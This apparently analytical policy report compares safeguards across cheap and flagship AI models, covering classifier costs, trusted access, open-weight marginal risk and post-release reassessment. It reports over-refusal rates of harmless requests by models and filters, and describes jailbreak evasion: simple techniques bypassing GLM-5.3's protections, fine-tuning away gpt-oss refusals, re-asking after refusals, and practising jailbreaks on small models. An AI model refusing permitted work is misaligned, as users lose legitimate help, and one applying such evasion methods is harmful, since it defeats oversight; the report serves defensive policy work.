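| Model | Output price per million tokens | Screening as a share of price | Share if screening costs 5.4 times less |
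|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 20% | 3.7% |

The last column uses a reduction in computing overhead reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The researchers had a small classifier screen every exchange and a larger, more accurate one check only those the small one flagged. The two-stage system was about as robust as a single larger classifier, with 5.4 times less overhead.

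The saving depends on how much compute the first stage uses and how much traffic it flags. If it uses a tenth as much compute as the second stage and flags 8.5% of traffic, the average is 0.1 + 0.085 = 0.185 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. This is a saving of 81.5%, about what the researchers reported.

The first stage should err toward flagging too much, since the second stage can't catch a dangerous exchange it never receives. Flagging a harmless exchange only sends it to the second stage. If the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of the 8.5% of traffic it receives, the system wrongly blocks 0.085% of all traffic.

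The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and found that combining them with text classifiers improved performance. A probe takes little computing to run because the model has already produced the activations. Most of the cost comes from building and testing the probe for each model. If that cost $2 million, it would add 2 cents per conversation for a model with 100 million conversations, but only 0.02 cents for one with 10 billion. A heavily used small model may therefore be one of the cheapest models, per conversation, to protect this way. This weakens the case for leaving activation classifiers off Luna to save money.

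Filters can also slow a model down. Notebookcheck reported that Astra's safeguards would sometimes flag ordinary work, which might slow, pause or stop tasks in ChatGPT and Codex. Delay matters especially for small models, because customers often choose them for speed. If a check adds a fifth of a second to each call, an agent that makes 200 calls in sequence takes 40 seconds longer. Pausing only suspicious answers, as OpenAI's activation classifiers do, avoids most of that delay.

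### Harmless users who get blocked

Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol, according to OpenAI. These were test requests, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

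In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and acknowledged that they can hinder harmless users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report that the new release's stricter cyber safeguards may affect some vulnerability research and security testing.

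Even a very accurate filter can block many harmless requests if the model is widely used. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it stops 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Those mistakes are worth accepting if the model could really help someone make a weapon. But if its help would have been useless to all 95, the filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests without preventing any harm. This is the best reason to drop a weapons filter from a model well below the danger threshold, and it gets stronger as more people use the model.

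Needless refusals can come from the model itself as well as from its filters. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Luna, tested without its filters, refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The company also notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's good results against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse. If users complain that a cheap model refuses too much, the developer should check whether the model or the filter is responsible before removing the filter.

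### Sharing one filter across the family

Developers can generally protect more people at little expense by reusing their flagship's text filter on cheaper models that have reached the danger threshold. They have already paid to define what the filter should block and to test it, and a two-stage design keeps the running cost low. OpenAI took this approach with the monitor it shares across all three GPT-5.6 models. The case for reuse is weaker for activation classifiers, which need separate training for each model, and for models that can't give dangerous help.

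If the smallest model and the flagship share a filter, an attacker could also look for a jailbreak on the smallest model, where the same money buys up to 80 times as many tokens, and then try it on the flagship.

The developer can make it harder for attackers to practice on the small model before attacking the flagship by counting requests blocked on the small model against the user's account on all its models. It can also give the flagship at least one layer of protection that the small model doesn't have. Leaving activation classifiers off Luna may therefore protect Sol slightly, because attackers can't use Luna to practice getting past them, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by Luna itself.

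### Accounts and trusted access

Trusted-access programs let a developer keep strict filters for most people while giving verified professionals more freedom. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets security professionals analyze malware and check software for flaws with fewer refusals. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individual members must turn on extra account security to keep access to the most capable cyber models. A similar program for biology is open only to organizations that OpenAI has vetted.

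These programs also cover cheaper models. For example, OpenAI lets eligible cyber defenders use GPT-6 Sol and Luna with fewer refusals. This reduces the harm from false alarms, because the people who most often need sensitive help can get it.

Vetting a customer for a trusted-access program costs about the same however little that customer spends. Five dollars buys 10 million tokens of output from Haiku 5.5, and few developers will check someone's credentials for a $5 sale. Students and hobbyists may also have no organization to vouch for them. The ordinary filter on a cheap model therefore has to be accurate enough for legitimate users who will never join the program.

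Account enforcement becomes more important as the number of users grows. It is also harder with cheap models, because many people may use them through other companies' products. If OpenAI bans a company's account over one user, it cuts off all the company's other customers. To avoid this, OpenAI lets companies attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic, so it can act against that user alone. Developers have good reason to require these identifiers for high-volume use of cheap models.

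Identifiers also help developers monitor activity across requests. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra can't connect or automatically pause requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. A small model that sorts documents or answers single questions may get mostly unconnected requests, so its developer would have trouble seeing patterns.

### Matching each layer to capability or exposure

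Weight security should depend almost entirely on a model's capability, since a thief can misuse a stolen model however many users it had. Account enforcement should depend almost entirely on the number of users, because it works by finding abuse among many users, including frauds that any model could assist. The other layers depend on both, and a developer can adjust each separately.

| Layer | Should mainly follow | What to do on a cheaper model |
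|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Both | Keep it, and measure needless refusals |
| Text filters for weapons and severe cyberattacks | Capability in each field | Keep them at CB-1 or High; consider dropping them where the model is well below the threshold |
| Limits on dual-use research | Capability in each field | Lighten them if the model is much weaker in that field, but keep them for suspicious accounts |
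| Activation classifiers | Capability first, then exposure | Add them if the model is dangerous enough; heavy use lowers the cost per conversation |
| Misalignment monitoring | Capability, behavior and permissions | Check a sample of ordinary work and all high-stakes work |
| Prompt-injection filters | Exposure and permissions | Strengthen them when many agents read outside material |
| Account enforcement | Exposure | Strengthen it as use grows, and share warnings across models |
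| Trusted access | Capability | Reserve the same sensitive abilities wherever the model has them |
| Protections on a fallback model | Capability of both models | Keep filters for every field in which it receives blocked requests |
| Weight security | Capability | Lighten it only if a thief would gain little |

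## Counting what rival and open-weight models already make available

A thief gains little by stealing a weak model when better ones are free to download. Developers can apply the same reasoning to other safeguards. If people can get the help Haiku 5.5 refuses them from another company's model, a strict filter on Haiku blocks some legitimate work and prevents little harm. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

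The argument has three premises: another model is about as good at the dangerous task, attackers can use it about as easily, and people who run into the filter will switch to it. The argument is stronger for cheaper models than for flagships, because models more capable than the cheaper ones are already on the market. The Risky Business newsletter made the case bluntly in a headline, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

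### What a filter prevents when attackers can go elsewhere

If a filter blocks every attacker it meets, the share of harm it prevents is:

1 − (share of blocked attackers who switch × their success with the other model, relative to this one)

Suppose a cheap model without a filter would contribute to 100 frauds a year. If 90% of the blocked fraudsters switch to another model and do 90% as well with it, 81 frauds still happen and the filter prevents 19. If only half switch, it prevents 55. The filter is nearly useless only when almost all the fraudsters switch and do almost as well with the other model.

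Preventing 19% of the harm may not be worth much for petty fraud, but it would be for a weapon that could kill a million people. If the unfiltered model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an attack each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and the filter would prevent 190 of them on average.

The other model may also be more capable than the filtered one. If 60% of blocked attackers switch and each does twice as much damage as they would have done with the filtered model, the filter increases the total harm from blocked attackers by a fifth. A developer worried about this could let more borderline requests through on a weak model and monitor the accounts that make them.

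### What the two frameworks allow

OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust the safeguards it requires in a field if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's and provide evidence that they are.

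Because the clause works field by field, a rival model that is good at hacking does not allow OpenAI to relax its biology filters. The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it should work between two similar companies, since they cannot both be more protective than each other. But it sets a very low floor when the rival has almost no safeguards. The main limit is then the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself.

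OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its safety committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the framework's three conditions apply to that step.

Anthropic's clause is more about whether to go ahead with a model than how strong its filters are. It applies if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it contributes little to that risk. Anthropic must then use its Risk Report to compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how that comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and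 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

Anthropic has little room to drop the weapons filters on a model like Haiku 5.5, which meets the CB-1 weapons threshold, because it plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections at that threshold whatever its competitors do. But its policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so there are no protections there that a comparison with rivals would have to override.

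Comparisons with rivals can also lead a developer to strengthen its protections. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's measure if it has strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor. OpenAI limits dual-use biology even on Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, while Anthropic limits it on Opus 5.5 but not on Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Anthropic already has a filter for this, so cost would be a weak reason not to extend it to the other two models, though the company could argue that the improvement would not be significant.

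Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how Anthropic's room for this kind of argument has grown. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund warn that relying on such a clause would give the company a reason to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. The approvals Anthropic now requires partly address this problem, since the approvers are less involved in the release but still belong to the company's governance.

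### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most to the argument because their risks are unavoidable. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a rival that runs its model on its own servers can quickly fix a weak filter.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

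The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

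These figures compare open models with the strongest closed ones. The developer of a cheaper model needs to compare its own model with the best open one in the dangerous field. If open models trail the frontier by six months and a company's small model trails it by a year, the open models are ahead of the small model.

A rival model, GLM-5.3, is almost certainly already more capable than Haiku 5.5 in cybersecurity. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who merely loaded a malicious page. Haiku 5.5 almost always failed when it tried to exploit known flaws in Chrome. The tests differ, but not enough to explain such a large difference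 in ability. The comparison is much less clear for Sonnet 5.5, which is far better at hacking than Haiku.

An overall index can't show how two models compare in a particular field. Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, 323 to 337, but Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat it 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. On a public set of scientific tasks, Kimi led 35.7 to 21.3.

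There is less public evidence about biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Being close on these tasks does not establish that a novice could make a weapon with GLM-5.2. A developer who cites the finding as a sign that help with known weapons is already available elsewhere should want better evidence before removing a weapons filter.

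### Whether a downloadable model is as easy to misuse

The best open models are too large for most people to run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily customers could initially run it themselves. At one byte per parameter, the model alone needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or fourteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal could rent the chips, but opening an account with an AI company is far simpler.

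People can use an open model without running it themselves. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot sells access to the model for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 has the same price. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within three days, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Other companies can also host a model once its weights are published, so a shortage at its developer need not keep anyone from using it.

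Haiku 5.5 still costs a twentieth as much as Kimi for short prompts, which matters to someone sending a million messages. But some open models are also very cheap. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost 28 cents. In another, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Simple fraud doesn't need a model of that size anyway. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

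Open models have much weaker safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, and AISI said that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. When V4-Pro refused a task, AISI simply asked again a few times.

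Someone who runs an open model privately also leaves no records with an AI company and has no account to lose. GLM-5.3 is therefore a better choice than Haiku 5.5 in almost every respect for a capable hacker who can spend $1,000, which is about the computing cost of each Firefox attack. A fraudster with no technical skill may still find it easier to use a hosted model that works immediately and costs almost nothing.

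Criminals' behavior so far suggests that many do not switch to open models. The attackers in Anthropic's misuse report and the makers of the phone malware PROMPTSPY used hosted models, although open ones were available. But GLM-5.3, a highly capable open model, came out only in August 2026, when the period covered by Anthropic's report was ending. Criminals' earlier choices may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do now.

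### How small increases add up

The total risk can rise a great deal even if each developer is right that its model adds little. Suppose companies accept any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. Fifteen successive releases at that limit would double the risk, and thirty would more than quadruple it.

Measurement error makes this easier to miss. If a test is accurate only to within several points, a model two points better than its rivals looks the same as them, and so does the next model, two points better again. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warned that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical level without any one of them making a clear jump. They recommended judging the absolute risk of a release as well as its marginal risk.

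Hosted models have a related problem. If two companies sell equally capable cheap models with weak filters, either can truthfully say that strengthening its own filters would only send attackers to the other. But if both strengthened their filters, attackers would have to look further.

Comparing models with a fixed point in the past prevents this drift. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore cannot drop below either threshold just because rivals have caught up. Rivals' current models still matter when a developer chooses safeguards, because the clauses on competitors apply at that stage. Anthropic has promised to disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what others have released.

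### Open weights below the frontier: gpt-oss

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its ways to make its safeguards harder to get past. As AISI points out, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. A determined attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards is close to 100%. The case for release then depends on what the model can do after someone has deliberately made it more dangerous.

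OpenAI tested this before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, is whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

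Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker might if they had real expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about protocols where another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

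The biology training helped, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But on OpenAI's tests, the modified model beat o3, an OpenAI model rated below High, only once, by one point. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Cyber training made little difference. Like o3, the model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably give the attacker away.

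OpenAI's safety committee concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unequal because they did not fine-tune the rival models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's answer to the question of marginal risk.

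The conclusion about absolute risk is less certain. The training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only basic tools. Someone with better data might have made the model more capable. The margin in biology may also have been small, since a month earlier OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

The test assumes an expert attacker with millions of dollars, although the High threshold in biology is about novices. This is less cautious than it may seem, because if one expert modifies the weights and publishes them, novices can download them. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed.

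People also keep finding better ways to use a model, so its future capabilities are uncertain. OpenAI plans to reassess its tests as those methods improve. If a reassessment is worrying, OpenAI can strengthen the filters on a hosted model, but it could do little more than warn people about gpt-oss. A developer therefore needs a larger margin below the threshold when it releases a model's weights than when it hosts the same model on its own servers.

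Releasing gpt-oss was still reasonable on this evidence, at least for cybersecurity, where the model was far from able to carry out a whole attack. As models improve, other developers will find it harder to make the same case. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### GLM-5.3: a delayed release

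Z.ai faced a harder decision a year later, because GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety reasons for delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

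Of GLM-5.3's three protections, only the training is part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring, which work only where Z.ai or another host chooses to use them. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove protections like these, so its argument for gpt-oss did not depend on them.

The delay did have some value, because defenders with access to strong closed models can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders. They add that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. But a delay helps mainly with flaws that already exist. The Firefox attacks relied on the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, and each round of fixes can create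 another such gap.

Z.ai could not have relied on the marginal-risk argument either, at least against other open models, because GLM-5.3 was ahead of them in cybersecurity. Now that GLM-5.3 has been released, developers of weaker models can argue that attackers already have it as an alternative, and in cybersecurity they will often be right.

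## Revisiting the decision after release

Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights changed the case for strict cyber filters on weaker models, even though those models stayed the same. A developer chooses safeguards using the evidence it has at launch, but people may use the model for a year or more, and most developments in that time are reasons for more protection.

### Why a sound decision goes stale

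People keep finding ways to get better results from an old model. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out abilities that its tests missed. A developer can allow for some of this in advance. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant by its scores at the highest effort setting, although customers received it at a low setting, so the rating would still hold if the model were later allowed to think for longer.

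A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, and its share of safe answers to difficult prompts about self-harm rose from 84.4% at launch to 93.7% in the June version. Since August, the name "GPT-5.6 Luna" has referred to two models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's update, ChatGPT got a new version while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the one from July. OpenAI assessed the new version separately and again rated it High in biology and cybersecurity.

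Use can grow suddenly, for instance when a company makes a cheap model the default for free users.

New evidence may show that a safeguard never worked as the developer believed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that the setting responsible had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

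The gap seems to have done no harm, but it was still open when Anthropic published a Risk Report in February. Anthropic missed the gap in that report because it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that other gaps exist.

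Developers also redefine the thresholds. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. Since then, it has covered only models that can stand in for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes its models may significantly help the relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants much stronger justification for changing a rule when a release depends on the change.

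### What sets off a new assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for full testing of existing models as well as new ones after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure the effect of better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

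This rule compared each model with the last one to have had a full assessment, so it was unclear when old small models were due for retesting. If every new flagship reset the deadline for all models, a small model might never be retested. If each model had its own deadline, Haiku 4.5 would have been due in April 2026, but Anthropic replaced the rule that February.

Version 2.2 also required more follow-up for models that already had strong protections. Anthropic had to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, and then check for that evidence. A model under ASL-2 had no equivalent review of its safeguards, so revisiting the decision to protect it lightly depended on someone retesting its abilities.

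Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires them to present evidence about each public model but does not require the evidence to be new. The February report, published under version 3.0, relied partly on a human trial of Sonnet 4 from the previous spring to assess the ASL-2 models. Risk Reports can also be out of date when they appear. The August report covered events only up to July 15, a delay that Mowshowitz says would have seemed fine a year earlier.

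OpenAI releases models so often that its triggers, such as new releases and changed products, lead it to review its current tiers every few months. These triggers work poorly for a model that stays on sale unchanged while its users get better at using it.

Neither company reassesses a model because its use has grown, but a developer could easily add such a trigger. If it calculated the expected harm at ten times the launch traffic and found that the safeguards would no longer be adequate, it should reassess the model well before traffic reaches that level. It could also require a new estimate of expected harm after any large price cut, or before making a model the default in a popular product.

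### How cheaper models crossed the thresholds

Cheaper models have reached one danger threshold after another, usually some months after a stronger model from the same company.

| Threshold | First model treated as reaching it | Cheaper or faster model treated the same way | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known weapons | Opus 4, May 2025 | Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | 17 months |
| OpenAI: High in biology | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 10 months |
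| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | A model released in February 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 3 months |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | 2 months |

GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick-answer models to get a High rating, and by July even Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, had the same ratings.

The gaps in the table get shorter, but this is weak evidence that small models are catching up faster. Anthropic went a year without releasing a new Haiku, so the 17-month gap partly reflects its release schedule. Sonnet 4.5, in the middle of the range, had ASL-3 protections by October 2025, five months after Opus 4. The ratings are also partly precautionary, and a company may become more cautious over time. GPT-6.2 Sol is a mid-priced model, so its Critical rating does little to show when the cheapest tier will reach that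 rating.

As the most capable models improve, cheaper ones repeatedly fall behind. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the cheaper tiers were again one level below it. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The middle tier reached Critical two months later.

Two months is very little time to build a safeguard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. When a flagship model crosses a threshold, the developer should therefore start preparing the same safeguards for the next tier down, without waiting for tests to show that the lower tier needs them.

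### The falling price of a fixed capability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $100 today and its price falls at that rate, the cost in later years is:

after one year: $100 ÷ 13 = $7.70

after two years: $100 ÷ 13² = $0.59

The price halves about every three months. Between two Risk Reports six months apart, it falls by a factor of 3.6.

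Much of this fall in price comes from small new models matching large old ones. Attackers get the lower price by switching to a cheap new model, so that model's safeguards matter most.

Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall in cost each year is for benchmarks, and the cost of a real attack may fall more slowly. But even a much slower fall would matter. Each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing. At Epoch AI's rate, the same attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

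A dangerous capability does not become safer when it becomes cheaper, so developers should not weaken its safeguards as its price falls. A stolen password is worth the same to a thief whether the attack cost $6 or $1,000, and far more people can afford $6. A developer that gave a model lighter protections because it was cheap would be reducing them just as the number of possible attackers grew.

As the price of a model falls, screening takes up a growing share of it, which gives the developer a commercial reason to cut screening. The developer can make the filter cheaper to run instead.

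A fixed capability can become less dangerous with time. Defenders fix software flaws, so a model that can exploit only the flaws of 2025 will be less useful to attackers in 2027. But in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An old model's cyber filters may therefore become unnecessary long before its biology filters do.

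### Older models still on sale

Stronger safeguards on a new model do not protect the old one, which may stay available for months or years. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, along with Sonnet 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and older models. No later change to Haiku 4.5's protections is known.

The ASL-2 protections against weapons misuse are a usage policy, refusal training, checks on fine-tuning and ways to report problems. They do not include a classifier that blocks dangerous answers in real time. The same report acknowledges that many publicly known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most models that lack such classifiers. Anthropic still judged that these models would add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers, because they were not capable enough. The case for keeping Haiku 4.5 under these protections therefore depends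 on whether its abilities were estimated correctly, not on how well the protections work.

Some of the evidence for that estimate is reassuring. In the trial of Sonnet 4, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times, or about 70% in this trial, so better tools would have to raise scores a great deal to reach it.

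Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on one long virology task and came close to the threshold, so the trial of Sonnet 4 is an imperfect substitute for a trial of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wrote in February that it reserves its expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where it has to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 was such a model, but Anthropic had released it without a human trial.

The release of Haiku 5.5 also gave some people a new reason to use Haiku 4.5. If Haiku 5.5's filters block a request, the user could try Haiku 4.5, which is weaker but had no such filter when last reported. Haiku 4.5 launched at ten times the price of Haiku 5.5, but that would hardly deter someone trying to make a weapon.

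Anthropic could address this cheaply with a text filter. At a hypothetical 10 cents per million tokens, the filter would add only 2% to Haiku 4.5's launch price for output, though it would wrongly block some biologists' requests. Anthropic could first repeat its automated tests with current tools, and not add the filter if the model's scores had barely changed.

A stronger reason than weapons risk to move customers off Haiku 4.5 may be that it is far easier to hijack than Haiku 5.5, and also easier to talk into breaking rules. When Anthropic had a simulated user press each model for election disinformation and similar material over several messages, Haiku 4.5 behaved properly throughout 93% of the conversations and Haiku 5.5 throughout 99%. A browser agent that still runs on Haiku 4.5 has the weaknesses that model had in 2025, and attackers have had a year to study them.

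### Signals that should prompt a change

Some changes need action before the next scheduled report. The table lists signals a developer can watch for between reviews and a sensible response to each.

| Signal | What to check | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or technique raises other models' scores | The model's dangerous skills, using the new technique | Treat it as over the threshold if the margin has gone |
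| Traffic passes the level the developer planned for | Expected harm and the capacity of monitoring | Strengthen account enforcement and prompt-injection filters |
| The model gains a browser, payments or other permissions | Hijacking and accidents in that kind of work | Limit permissions and require confirmation |
| A universal jailbreak becomes public | Whether the filters stop it, and how useful the answers are | Retune the filters |
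| The flagship crosses a new threshold | How far behind the cheaper models are | Start building the same safeguards for them |
| New evidence casts doubt on a stronger model's rule-out | Every weaker model cleared by comparison with it | Test those models directly |

Misuse reports can also signal that a model's protections need revisiting. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) measures how much AI helped each attacker by the speed, scale and depth of the harm. If attacks made with a cheap model are growing in scale, the model needs stronger account enforcement even if its abilities have not changed.

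### From retuned filters to withdrawal

Retuning a filter disturbs customers least. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly, either to strengthen them or to make them cheaper to run. Before a significant change, it generally pays outside hackers to attack the new version. Its regular program offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

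Retuning does nothing if the filter is switched off. A developer should therefore regularly test every route to the model, including those that only staff and contractors use, by sending requests that the filter ought to block. These tests would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap in days instead of eleven months.

If a model turns out to need much stronger protection after release, the developer can restrict it while building the new safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy suggested blocking some answers, sending requests in the dangerous field to a less capable model, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the full safeguards were ready. Version 3.4 no longer sets out these steps, so outsiders know less about what would lead Anthropic to withdraw a model.

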